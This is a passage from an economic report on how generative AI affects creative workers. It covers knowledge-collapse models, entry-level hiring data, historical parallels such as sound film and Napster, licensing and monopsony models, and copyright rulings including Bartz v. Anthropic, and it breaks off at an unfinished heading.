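Accurate AI advice about a particular case makes it less worthwhile to work the case out for oneself. People put in less effort, make better decisions for the moment and add less to the common stock of general knowledge. That stock also goes out of date as the world changes. If *X* is the stock, *A* is what this generation adds and *Σ*² measures how fast the world changes, the next generation inherits

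*X*′ = 1 / (1/(*X* + *A*) + *Σ*²).

If the stock of general knowledge is *X* = 5, people add *A* = 5, and *Σ*² = 0.1, the next generation also starts with 5. If people add only 1, it starts with 3.75. General knowledge makes a particular case worth studying, so a smaller stock discourages effort further.

This becomes a downward spiral if people respond strongly enough to incentives. When the stock is close to zero and halves, keeping it steady takes a quarter of the effort it took before. If people cut their effort by 2 percent for every 1 percent fall in the reward, their effort only halves, and the stock recovers. If they cut it by more than 4 percent, the stock shrinks again. At 6 percent, for example, their effort falls to an eighth.

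Above that line, general knowledge always vanishes in the long run once AI passes a certain level of accuracy. With less accurate AI, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it has a large stock of it. Below the line, the stock shrinks gradually as AI improves, and approaches zero if AI becomes accurate without limit. In both cases, improving AI past some level of accuracy makes people worse off, so premise 4 could be false for today's AI and true for a later version.

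A response of more than 4 percent is very strong. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that required training, as in medicine, keeps effort from falling so sharply. Illustrators don't have to train, so their trade may be more fragile.

Two other assumptions fit illustration less well. In the model, advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge, but a café owner who knows nothing about design can still use an AI poster. The model also assumes that general knowledge goes out of date, at a rate set by *Σ*². If *Σ*² is zero, the stock of knowledge can never shrink. Perspective and anatomy hardly go out of date, so the danger is mainly to knowledge of current taste. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that adds to general knowledge by itself. The stock then never reaches zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it.

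### Do older experts prevent a collapse?

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is the same age and has the same motives. Real communities also include older people who spend their time passing on what they know, as grandmothers do, and AI advice gives them no reason to stop. Their teaching would keep adding to the stock when beginners put in less effort, so the stock could not reach zero.

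Robbins is right about the mathematics, since the teaching works like the knowledge that AI adds in the extended model. But the stock could still settle at a low level. Experienced illustrators were once beginners, so if one generation never trained, few people would be left to teach the next.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) includes older experts in its model and still finds that automation can do lasting harm. Beginners in the model learn by working beside an expert and later become as skilled as that expert. Suppose the best animation studios train 60 of every 100 junior animators and ordinary studios train the other 40. If AI lets the best studios manage with 30 juniors, the other 30 may find jobs at ordinary studios. Nobody is out of work, and total output rises. But the next generation has half as many animators with the best training,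 so fewer can pass it on.

Ide shows that the combined income of present and future generations can fall as a result. Juniors would pay for a place at a top studio, but they have no savings and their wages can't go below zero. Combined income rises instead if AI saves the best experts enough time to run more projects and take on more juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, though the evidence on where displaced graduates go is only anecdotal.

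### Who is hiring beginners?

The most detailed hiring data cover American workers in all occupations, not just creative trades. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of people. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

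Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it appears mainly in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, a pattern that high interest rates or remote work wouldn't explain.

Job advertisements show a similar split. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), American entry-level postings fell by 7.5 percent in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7 percent. People with at least three years' experience sent 76 percent of the applications for entry-level jobs. A PwC analysis of more than a billion postings, described in Fortune (2026), suggests that entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI survive but increasingly require skills that beginners don't have.

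Evidence from creative work is thinner and comes mostly from Britain. Creative Access, an organisation that helps under-represented people into creative careers, has seen entry-level roles decline on its jobs board. It blames economic pressure and changing business models as well as AI.

The Advertising Association's *AI and Employment in Advertising* gives a reason to suspect AI of reducing entry-level hiring, since juniors have traditionally entered the industry by doing the repetitive tasks that are easiest to automate. But employers also hire fewer beginners when business is slow. Creative Lives in Progress' *Where have all the entry-level creative jobs gone?* notes that British vacancies of all kinds are at their lowest in a decade, apart from the pandemic years. None of this evidence covers animators, translators or journalists separately.

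May (2026), in *D&AD: creative jobs change faster than students can train*, describes a survey of 3,444 students and recent graduates by D&AD, a design and advertising organisation. Of these, 43 percent said the role they had trained for only partly existed in the form they expected, yet 73 percent felt prepared to enter the industry. The survey gives clearer evidence that jobs are changing than of how many are left.

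Demand for creative skills in general may be holding up. *AI has not reduced demand for creativity skills, new analysis finds* (Newcastle University, 2025) reports on a study of more than 168 million British job postings. But beginners could still lose out even if overall demand stays level. *Creativity and AI in the Post-ChatGPT Labour Market* (Wang, Baksy and colleagues, 2025) finds that employers increasingly ask for creativity and AI skills together, particularly in high-skilled roles.

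### Could AI train beginners itself?

An AI tutor could make up for lost fees by reducing the practice beginners need. In the picture-book example, a beginner paid $40 a drawing loses $80 on each and gains $3,000 from the book. She will still train if she needs 37 drawings or fewer, so a tutor that cut the necessary practice by about a quarter would make training worthwhile.

How much a newcomer learns with AI depends largely on how they use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that learners can use the same AI tool in two ways, which makes it hard to judge their skill from records of their practice. An art student, for example, can ask the tool why the hand she drew looks wrong or ask it to draw a new one.

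The paper cites evidence that after doctors began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. These doctors were losing a skill they already had, which is different from never acquiring one. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite an experiment closer to creative work, by Kosmyna and others, in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments.

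The rise in new ebooks on Amazon and newcomers' AI images on Pixiv suggest that more people are publishing. Prospects Luminate, a British careers service, argues that AI lowers barriers to entry in music and writing. Adobe reports that about 12 million Americans are training to move into creative work.

Publishing isn't the same as learning, though. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the writers helped by AI ideas each wrote only one story, so we can't tell whether they would later write better without help. The less active half of Pixiv's established illustrators posted somewhat more after AI images arrived. This is more hopeful, because most of them were still doing their own drawing.

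If so many people want to learn, the supply of illustrators may survive the loss of small jobs. Creative Access' *Progress under pressure* (2026) describes a current oversupply of junior talent. But beginners who can't find paid work have to practise unpaid, which is easier for those with family money. In the organisation's survey, which drew almost 300 responses, more than four in five creative workers reported financial pressure and two-thirds had considered leaving the industry. Training could therefore continue while fewer kinds of people can afford it, and illustrators would then have fewer unusual ideas to borrow from one another.

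## Did earlier cheap technologies ruin creative markets?

Creative workers have lost income to cheap technology before. Recorded sound replaced cinema musicians around 1930, photo websites undercut professional photographers in the 2000s, and file sharing reduced the income from recorded music after 1999. Each change affected workers, the supply of new work and audiences quite differently.

### Cinema musicians and "canned music"

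Silent films needed live music. In 1926 about 22,000 musicians worked in American cinemas, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in Allegro, the magazine of the New York musicians' union. By the start of 1931, about 13,000 of the country's 22,000 cinemas could play sound films. To estimate the loss of jobs, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) used records of a levy that all working members of the musicians' union had to pay. The number of theatre musicians paying it fell from 19,780 in the financial year 1928–29 to 9,795 two years later.

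The Depression could have caused some of this loss, so for a second study that year the Bureau of Labor Statistics chose Washington, D.C., which it believed had suffered less from the slump than any other city of its size. Recorded music had displaced 60 percent of the musicians in cinemas for white audiences there and 91 percent of those in cinemas for Black audiences. Sound film was therefore probably the main cause of the loss.

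Cinema chains' claim that the new equipment had created more jobs for projectionists than it had eliminated for musicians is doubtful. The union of projectionists and stagehands grew by only about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931, and the number of projectionists in Washington hardly changed. The people hired as projectionists were also not the musicians who had lost their jobs.

A cinema that dismissed a 15-piece orchestra could save close to $50,000 a year, and sound equipment cost at most $15,000, so the equipment could pay for itself within four months. But most cinemas had employed between one and seven musicians. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, cites a small-cinema pianist who had earned about $40 a week. At that wage, even the cheapest equipment took more than four years to pay for itself. Small cinemas presumably bought it mainly because audiences wanted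 sound. Weekly attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930.

The American Federation of Musicians spent over $500,000 on advertisements to try to turn the public against "canned music", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. One advertisement showed a robot plucking a harp while a dog howled, and Time magazine reported that it ran in some 600 newspapers. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* quotes the union's announcement that nearly 1.8 million people had joined its Music Defense League in 60 days.

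People still went to sound films, much as the travellers in Alfred Kahn's railway story kept using their cars. To join the league, people only had to send in a form from a newspaper, so we can't infer from the membership figure whether they would have paid enough to keep the musicians. Strikes and pickets also failed, and the New York union gave up its campaign in July 1937.

New music continued, but different people made it. Film studios that had employed two to four musicians now kept two or more orchestras, and they competed for songwriters. Fox gave George and Ira Gershwin a $100,000 contract for a single film. Some variety disappeared, since a silent film had sounded different each time an orchestra accompanied it. Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, found that the change to sound also ended the careers of many minor actors as well as stars.

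### More photographers, the same money

In the 2000s, websites such as iStockphoto let amateurs sell pictures for as little as about a dollar, far less than traditional photo agencies charged. A small business that bought one made much the same choice as the café owner with her AI poster.

The economist Joel Waldfogel, who co-wrote the study of AI books with Reimers, has examined what happened to American creators in this period. The table uses census survey figures from his 2022 work, *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*.

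| Occupation | Number in 2000 | Number in 2016 | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographers | 150,000 | Nearly 250,000 | Did not rise |
| Musicians and singers | 200,000 | Almost 280,000 | Rose |
| Writers and authors | Under 200,000 | Over 300,000 | Rose |
| Actors, producers and directors | 200,000 | Nearly 300,000 | Rose |

Average earnings fell in all four occupations. In photography they fell by roughly 40 percent or more, because at least 60 percent more people were sharing the same total earnings or less. Waldfogel found that earnings stayed fairly stable at the top and in the middle but dropped at the bottom, which suggests that low-earning newcomers pulled the averages down. Their arrival can't fully explain the fall in photography, because they must have earned something, and if total earnings didn't rise, the other photographers together earned less.

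These figures don't isolate the effect of the photo websites, because they also cover wedding and news photographers and because digital cameras made it cheaper to enter the trade. But they are evidence against the simple prediction that people stop making pictures for money when the price collapses. Buyers could get cheap pictures, and more people were trying to sell them. We can't tell from the number of photographers whether expensive work, such as a month-long foreign assignment, became rarer.

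### Recorded music after Napster

In 1999, a program called Napster began letting people copy songs from one another's computers for free. An album cost about $15 at the time, so a listener who downloaded one saved that much, and her money alone would not have decided whether the band could afford to record another. But if millions of listeners did the same, bands might stop recording, leaving everyone with less new music. Listeners would end up worse off only if the supply of good new music fell.

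*How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age* (Waldfogel, 2017) shows that American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half after 1999, adjusted for inflation. Researchers found it hard to prove that downloading was the cause, because the songs people copy most are also the ones they buy most. Some thought that free songs might increase sales, as radio had eventually seemed to. But surveys of individual listeners mostly found that those who copied music bought less of it, and most researchers now blame unpaid copying for most of the decline.

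Recorded-music sales took a long time to recover. Fortune (2017) reported that retail sales in 2016 had their biggest rise since 1998, but were still only half their 1999 level. RIAA's *Year-End Recorded Revenue Report* (2026), from the American record companies' trade association, puts 2025 revenue at a record $11.5 billion. That is a wholesale figure, so it isn't comparable with the older retail totals, and consumer prices have nearly doubled since 1999.

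Even so, the number of new recordings released each year roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010. Many of the new songs could have been bad, so Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, measured quality in three ways. One was an index of how many acclaimed works came out each year. As he explains in an article for VoxEU, he built it from 88 lists by critics, such as Rolling Stone's 500 best albums of all time.

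The other two measures used radio play and sales. If music had got worse after Napster, radio stations and buyers would have turned back to older songs. Songs lose listeners as they age, so Waldfogel compared songs from different years after adjusting for age. To take invented figures, suppose three-year-old songs got 6 percent of radio play in 2004 and 8 percent in 2008. Songs from 2005 would then have a larger share at that age than songs from 2001 did, which would suggest that listeners liked them better.

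Earlier cheap technologies didn't ruin creative markets. The critics' index fell in the late 1990s and then levelled off. The indices based on radio and sales rose after 1999, and the radio index reached its highest level since the 1970s.

These measures describe a year's music as a whole. With three times as many releases, listeners could still gain by finding more songs they loved, even if the typical song was worse. A greater limitation is that the data end by 2010, so they cover only about the first decade after Napster. They also don't show how much good music there would have been if revenue had not fallen.

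### Why the music kept coming

Waldfogel's explanation is that costs fell along with revenue. The music industry's international trade body had estimated that releasing a new artist's album in the traditional way cost $1 million. With digital tools, a musician could record on a home computer and put a song on iTunes for about $10.

Lower costs helped listeners more than one might expect, because record companies were bad at predicting hits. Suppose the companies used to release 100 of every 300 albums that musicians wanted to make, and one album in ten is good no matter who chooses them. Releasing all 300 then produces 30 good albums instead of 10. If the companies could have picked the best 100 in advance, the other 200 would have added little. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that the extra music benefited listeners about 20 times as much as it would have if success were perfectly predictable.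 Independent labels, which often signed artists the big companies didn't want, increased their share of top-selling albums from about 12 percent to 35 percent between 2000 and 2010.

Piracy had a different effect where costs did not fall. *Piracy and new product creation* (Telang and Waldfogel, 2018) studies India between 1985 and 2000, when video recorders and cable television let people watch films without paying for them. Film revenues fell by a third to a half, and the number of new films, which had grown steadily since 1960, fell markedly. Telang and Waldfogel estimate that each 10 percent fall in revenue reduced the number of new films by 2 to 7 percent. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Does Piracy Undermine Product Creation?*, Telang argues that India is the better test of piracy because other conditions changed little. The evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to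 conclude from Napster that creators will keep working whatever happens to their income.

Some of the abundance after Napster may also have been temporary. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Waldfogel pointed out that authors had a backlog of books they hadn't been able to publish, and that Netflix and Amazon were spending heavily to outdo each other. Hollywood's job losses since 2022 are consistent with that spending having been temporary.

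Musicians came to depend more on concerts. Waldfogel cites Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen's finding that digital distribution increased ticket sales, at least for lesser-known artists, and Connolly and Krueger's finding that ticket prices had risen. Politano describes recordings as loss-making advertisements for concerts and merchandise. A month's access to nearly all recorded music now costs listeners about as much as one album did in 2000.

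### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Napster users could copy a song only after somebody had recorded it. Listeners who wanted new music still needed musicians, which gave musicians a chance to make up the lost income in other ways. Generative AI can produce the new song itself, so it is a more serious threat to musicians than Napster was. It may be a less serious threat to listeners, because new songs would keep appearing even if many musicians gave up. Listeners would still lose out if the AI songs were worse than the ones they replaced, or if the software needed new human music to stay varied.

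Sound film is a closer parallel to generative AI in one respect, because it permanently eliminated the job of the pianists who accompanied silent films. But someone still had to compose the score and perform it once for the recording. A music generator can replace the composer and the studio orchestra too.

Like the digital tools of the 2000s, AI makes new work cheaper to produce. An illustrator who uses it may be able to live on lower fees, as musicians with home studios could, and the extra books people make with AI already seem to benefit readers modestly. An illustrator who draws everything by hand is more like the Indian film-makers, because her fees fall but her costs don't. The experience after Napster is therefore better evidence that new pictures will remain plentiful than that people will keep drawing them by hand.

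The move to concerts also relied on pirated songs making their singers better known, which AI songs don't do. Suppose a band earns $2 an album and sells 10,000 albums. After Napster it sells only 4,000, but 20,000 people download the album, and 2 percent of them come to a concert where the band earns $30 a ticket. The band loses $12,000 in album sales and gains $12,000 from the 400 tickets. If AI songs take the same 6,000 sales, the band loses the $12,000 without gaining new listeners who might come to a concert.

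### Can live and personal work take the place of concerts?

A defender of AI could reply that creators will still sell what software can't provide, such as a live performance or a book by a particular person. In-person entertainment is still growing while jobs in digital media decline. A novelist's fans may reject an imitation, however good, and some may pay to hear her read.

The history of sound film gives this reply mixed support, because live work was a refuge only while enough people would pay extra for it. In 1931 the grandest cinemas, such as the Roxy in New York, still employed orchestras of 50 to 75 musicians, because the orchestra was an attraction in itself. But talking pictures also drew audiences away from live theatre. In June 1929, 20 of the 22 managers at a convention of theatre company managers complained that sound films were destroying their business. By 1936 the New York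 musicians were campaigning to bring back live acts that cinemas had dropped.

Illustrators would find it harder than musicians to make the same shift to live work. A singer can perform for 5,000 people at once, but an illustrator drawing portraits at a wedding serves a few dozen guests. She could also paint murals, teach classes or sell prints to her followers. This work may support her, but it doesn't necessarily pay for new book covers, whereas touring gives a band a reason to keep writing songs.

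People who already have an audience also find it easier to sell personal work. Readers may buy a picture book because they love its illustrator, but hardly anyone knows who drew the spot illustration in a magazine or the poster in a café window. A beginner could once sell such drawings before anyone knew her name.

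## Would paying creators for training data solve the problem?

Creators who lose customers to AI could still earn money from it if AI companies paid for the works they train on. Many creators think the companies owe them that money, but whether payment would keep new human work coming is a separate question. Paying a dead novelist's heirs may be fair, but it won't lead to another book from her. AI companies owe nothing to a beginner who hasn't published anything, yet a grant to that beginner may lead to several books.

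Paying creators for training data could help sustain new work in two ways. It could make AI pictures so expensive that buyers like the café owner go back to illustrators, or it could replace enough of the illustrators' lost income for them to keep working.

### When one company sets the price

The usual economic argument for licensing comes from Ronald Coase. If the law makes clear that creators own their works, they and the AI companies can negotiate a price that suits both. Sceptics usually reply that no company can negotiate with millions of illustrators. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that licences would disappoint even if negotiating cost nothing.

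In this model, creators sell work to a single AI company, which earns more when that work improves its software's answers. If the company can take the work for free, creators make no effort. This overstates the real effect because the model has no other customers, whereas a novelist also has readers.

Licences restore only some of the lost effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new picture by an illustrator is worth $100 to the AI company. Her first picture costs her $1 in time and trouble, and each one after that costs $1 more than the last, because she has to give up better and better uses of her time. She makes 50 pictures if the company pays $50 for each, and 100 if it pays $100. The company makes no profit at $100, and its largest profit comes at $50, where it makes $50 on each of 50 pictures, or $2,500.

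So the company offers $50 and gets 50 pictures. Nearly all of the next 50 would have cost less to make than the $100 each was worth, but nobody makes them. Economists call this kind of buying power monopsony.

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani gave a different explanation in an earlier draft of *Market Design for AI* (January 2026), arguing that creators underinvest partly because their work overlaps. An illustrator who sells her pictures to an AI company also sells part of what similar illustrators offer, since the software can learn some of the same things from either. Suppose a second illustrator joins the first and their work overlaps by half (a correlation of 0.5 in the draft's formula). Each picture is then worth only $67 to the company, which offers $33 for it, and each illustrator makes 33 pictures.

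The price is lower, but so is the best number of pictures, which has fallen from 100 to 67 each because pictures that repeat one another are less useful for training. The illustrators still make half as many as they should, just as they would without any overlap, so the lower price does not mean further damage. The July version by Dai and colleagues therefore attributes the shortfall to the company's buying power, and overlap affects only which creators bear it.

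Suppose one illustrator has an unusual style and another follows the current fashion. Every picture by the unusual illustrator is worth $100 for training. The fashionable illustrator's pictures all have the same look, so her tenth is worth only $25 and her twentieth $11. Both have the same costs as before.

| | Unusual style | Fashionable style |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of pictures | 100 | 15 |
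| Number made when the company sets the price | 50 | 11 |
| Share of the best number | 50% | About 72% |
| Price per picture | $50 | $11 |

The company saves a lot by holding down the price of work it would otherwise buy in quantity. It saves little on the fashionable illustrator, because it needs only a few of her pictures and the first few are valuable. The unusual illustrator still earns more per picture, but her output falls further short of the best amount, which Dai and colleagues call the originality penalty. Even in a very large market of similar creators, each produces about 79 percent of the best amount.

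In one of the paper's examples, the two creators' work overlaps. The more original creator puts in about two-thirds of the ideal effort. The more conventional one puts in nearly twice her ideal effort, because the company uses her to make up part of the shortfall.

These figures apply only if there is one buyer. If several AI companies bid for the same pictures, the price should rise towards $100, and an illustrator can also license one picture to all of them. But expensive licences could keep new AI companies out, which would leave fewer bidders.

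### When the buyer can't recognise originality

Dai and colleagues also consider a company that pays everyone the same price because it can't check who is original. Suppose its offer attracts nine fashionable illustrators for every unusual one. An unusual picture is worth $100 to the company, but it already has so many fashionable pictures that another is worth almost nothing. Ten pictures are then worth little more than $100 in total, so the company can't pay more than about $10 for each without losing money. At that price the unusual illustrator makes ten pictures instead of 100, or finds other work.

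In the model, a higher price attracts even more of the fashionable illustrators, so scarcity doesn't bring her back by raising the price, as it normally would. Better AI makes things worse because conventional creators rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and the company has less reason to pay for that work. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision.

If all the original creators leave, the company can't raise the AI's accuracy above a certain limit by buying more fresh human work from the others. For one simple set of parameter values, that limit is half what it would be if those creators didn't use AI. Unlike ordinary model collapse, this can happen even if the AI never trains on its own output.

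The argument is weaker if companies can identify original work. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would stay if a company could pay them separately. Programs can already measure how much a picture resembles others, but an unusual picture can still be useless.

### An intermediary that bargains for everyone

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would negotiate for all creators at once, much as ASCAP and BMI license songs for American songwriters. An AI company can easily do without any one illustrator. Suppose two similar illustrators each have a portfolio worth $1,000 to the company on its own, but the two portfolios together are worth only $1,333. The company loses $333 if one illustrator refuses to sell and $1,333 if both refuse.

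A high price per picture would not work on its own, though. The first illustrator makes 100 pictures, the best number, only if she gets $100 for the last one. If the company paid $100 for all of them, it would make no profit and have no reason to buy. The intermediary therefore combines a price per picture with a fixed sum. For example, the company could pay $100 for each of 100 pictures and get $2,500 back.

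| | Company sets the price | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 50 | 100 |
| Company pays, after any refund | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Company's gain | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Illustrator's costs | $1,275 | $5,050 |
| Illustrator's gain | $1,225 | $2,450 |

The illustrator gains twice as much as before and the company loses nothing. She still has a reason to make the hundredth picture, because the refund doesn't depend on how many she makes. Dai and colleagues call the fixed sum a subsidy or a fee. In this example it is a fee, which the intermediary could deduct from her earnings. An illustrator whose work overlaps heavily with other people's could receive a subsidy instead.

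The intermediary also has to divide the money among creators according to what each adds to the whole collection. The proposal assumes the intermediary knows how original each creator is, what their work costs them and what they could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues say this assumption makes the proposal a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

The January draft described its market design as especially preliminary. It included a bonus for original creators, paid for by a charge on popular work, and warned that the conventional majority might vote to abolish it. The July version replaces the bonus with the fixed sums and proves that they work under its assumptions, but leaves several problems open:

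- **Membership.** Creators may not join unless the law requires it. An exemption from competition law would probably also be necessary, since the intermediary would be fixing prices on behalf of rivals.
- **Prices.** The intermediary can base its first prices on what readers and clients have paid for similar work. If people start making work mainly for AI companies, it will have no such prices to go by.
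- **Honesty.** A private intermediary might serve its own interests instead of its members'.

Creators in the January draft can't sell directly to consumers. Farboodi and colleagues planned to add that option, but the July version doesn't include it. So the model can show whether licence fees encourage people to make work for AI companies, but it doesn't include customers who choose between human and AI work, such as a café owner deciding between an illustrator and an AI poster.

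### What the courts have decided

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that training is fair use.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could legally train its Claude models on books it had bought, but had no right to download millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books by July 2026, when the court gave the settlement final approval.

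An author who shares the rights with a publisher may get less than $3,000. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were due in the week of 23 November and would cover about 70 percent of each award. Authors and publishers who disagreed on how to split the money would have to wait for a later round.

The settlement compensates authors for piracy, not for training. Under the same ruling, an AI company could train on a new novel by buying one copy for perhaps $20, and the author would get only her usual royalty on that copy.

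In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, another judge ruled that training Meta's Llama models on pirated books was fair use. He added that authors with better evidence could win, and suggested they argue market dilution. An AI that has learned from novels can produce thousands of competing ones, which may reduce a novelist's sales even if none copies a sentence of hers. The judge in *Bartz* had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books.

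Authors now have some of the evidence that was missing. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per AI-free book had fallen in most genres, though they did not show that AI was the cause. A court that accepted the dilution argument would ask whether the market for the author's book was harmed, and it could find harm even if readers gained more than authors lost. So AI companies might have to pay authors even if premise 4, that the shared loss exceeds the private savings, is false.

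The US Copyright Office, whose 2025 report also supported the dilution argument, expects courts to decide case by case whether a company needs a licence. Dai and colleagues think the resulting uncertainty may discourage both creators and developers.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence had used editorial notes from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court in September that copyright protected the notes and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because its purpose was very similar to Westlaw's and it aimed to compete with Westlaw directly.

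The ruling may not help novelists much. Ross's tool was not generative, and Jahner (2026) notes in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that it competed more directly with the original than the AI systems in the larger lawsuits do. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect creators to try using the court's reasoning in those cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling for misapplying the merger doctrine, which denies protection when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

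By contrast, a 2019 European Union directive lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner opts out. One illustrator who opts out has little to bargain with, because companies can still use similar work by others. In the earlier example, the company loses only $333 when one of two similar portfolios disappears.

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image model was not itself an unlawful copy of Getty Images' photographs. Neither ruling gives illustrators a general right to payment whenever a company trains on their work.

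### A different test of who deserves payment

Copyright infringement usually depends on whether a new work resembles an old one. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* proposes that it depend instead on whether the AI could have produced the new work without the old one in its training data. Under this test, if only one illustrator has ever drawn trumpets in a certain way, an AI picture that depends on her drawings would infringe her copyright. If two illustrators draw them that way, neither would have a claim, because the AI could have learned it from the other.

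This test favours original creators, unlike the market for licences, which penalises originality. But it might help very few people. The paper proves that if unusual works are extremely rare, almost everything the AI can make becomes permissible as the collection of works grows. If unusual works keep appearing often enough, some AI output may always infringe.

The paper also describes two earlier models relevant to whether payment encourages new work. Gans (2024) finds that copyright protection helps when a company trains a small AI model on works whose owners it can identify and pay. For AI models trained on much of the web, protection could help or hurt, and Gans suggests allowing the training but letting creators claim compensation for harm. Yang and Zhang (2025) find that free use can be beneficial while human work is plentiful but is harmful when new human work is scarce. A rule that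 suited the first image generators might therefore be wrong for later ones.

### Collective licences, levies and record company deals

A collective licence lets a company use many works for a single fee, which an organisation divides among its members. In a statutory scheme, the law permits the use in return for payment, so owners can't refuse. The United States has such schemes for recording songs and for retransmitting television broadcasts by cable. Many European countries charge a levy on products people use to copy music and films at home, and a government could charge a similar levy on AI services.

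These schemes avoid millions of separate negotiations. That may be enough for a songwriter who wants payment when a bar plays her song. Avoiding them would not by itself solve the problem in the model of Dai and colleagues, in which creators earn too little even when negotiating costs nothing. A collective licence would also have to get creators a better price, and a statutory scheme would need the government to set the right one.

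Many creators also don't own the rights to their work. An opinion article in Bot Populi argues that copyright usually belongs to film studios, record companies and publishers, so licensing payments may do little for the people who made the work. It cites Spotify's agreements with Universal, Sony and Warner, which let Spotify use their music for AI tools and include some compensation for artists. The article calls that compensation nominal but gives no figures. It also cites Lionsgate, a film studio that let the AI company Runway train on its films.

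A musician's share of such a deal depends on her contract. If her record company receives $1 million and owes its artists 20 percent, they share $200,000. If the contracts don't cover AI licences, the artists may get nothing, even though the AI company has paid in full.

### Would the café owner go back to her illustrator?

The café owner would go back to her illustrator only if the AI poster cost at least $140 more or was worth that much less to her.

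Paying for training data is unlikely to add that much. OpenAI's image models produce more than 150 billion pictures a year. If OpenAI paid $1.5 billion a year for training data, the amount of Anthropic's settlement, the cost would be about one cent a picture. OpenAI might not pass on even that cent, because it would pay the same for training data whether or not the café owner generated another poster.

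A levy on each sale would be more likely to affect prices. If $2 of the café owner's $10 cost goes to the AI company, a 30 percent levy adds at most 60 cents. A tax large enough to change her decision would have a different purpose, like the automation tax in Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

Licensing could matter more if owners refused to sell and the AI got much worse as a result. The AI poster's value to her would have to fall from $250 to below $110. But an AI company doesn't need every picture. Adobe says it trains its Firefly image models on licensed and public-domain pictures, and a poster made with Firefly replaces a commission just as well as any other AI poster.

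### Can licence money pay for the next picture?

Payments for past work can still help creators survive. A novelist might use her settlement money to take three months off work to write. But she gets the same amount if she never writes again, so the payment gives her no extra reason to write unless she expects her next book to earn a similar fee.

Regular fees could make a real difference to some careers. The beginner who wanted to illustrate a children's book gave up because she would have lost $1,000. If an AI company paid $3,000 to train on the book and she got half, she would make $500 instead. She would still have to do her 50 practice drawings at a loss first. But companies have little reason to pay $3,000 if they can legally buy a copy and train on that.

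Fees for single pictures would be far smaller. LAION-5B, a collection used to train image generators, contains 5.3 billion images, according to Bot Populi. Dividing $1.5 billion equally among them would pay 28 cents per image. An illustrator with 500 pictures in the collection would receive about $140, less than half the price of one $300 commission. The beginner would receive $14 for her 50 practice drawings.

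| Scheme | Would the café owner switch back? | Does it pay for new work? | Does it reach people outside the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement for pirated books | No | No | No |
| Individual licences | Very unlikely | Yes, but too little if there is one buyer | Only once they have work to sell |
| Record company deals | Very unlikely | Depends on artists' contracts | Rarely |
| Intermediary with fixed sums | Very unlikely | Yes, if it can judge originality | Only if it buys from newcomers |
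| Levy shared among owners of past works | Unlikely | Very little | No |
| Levy spent on new commissions | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |

A levy spent on commissions works best because payment doesn't depend on past work, so even an illustrator who had never published a picture could apply for a commission. A levy of one cent on each picture OpenAI generates would raise about $1.5 billion a year, enough for around 5 million commissions at $300 each.

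Such a levy would be hard to run well. Somebody would have to decide which pictures to commission, without a customer like the café owner, who knows what she wants in her window. Applicants could take the $300 and generate the picture with AI, much as fraudsters collect royalties on songs nobody has listened to. Some of the money would go to illustrators for pictures they would have drawn anyway, so the levy would produce fewer than 5 million extra pictures.

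## What else could change the choice each person faces?

The café owner saves $140 by generating her poster, and appealing to her conscience doesn't change that. A measure can change her decision by reducing what she gains by using AI instead of an illustrator, for instance by making AI more expensive or human work more valuable to her. It can also ensure that she gives up the $140 only if enough other buyers do the same. Measures that do neither may help illustrators, but they won't change what buyers choose.

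### Contracts that bind every studio

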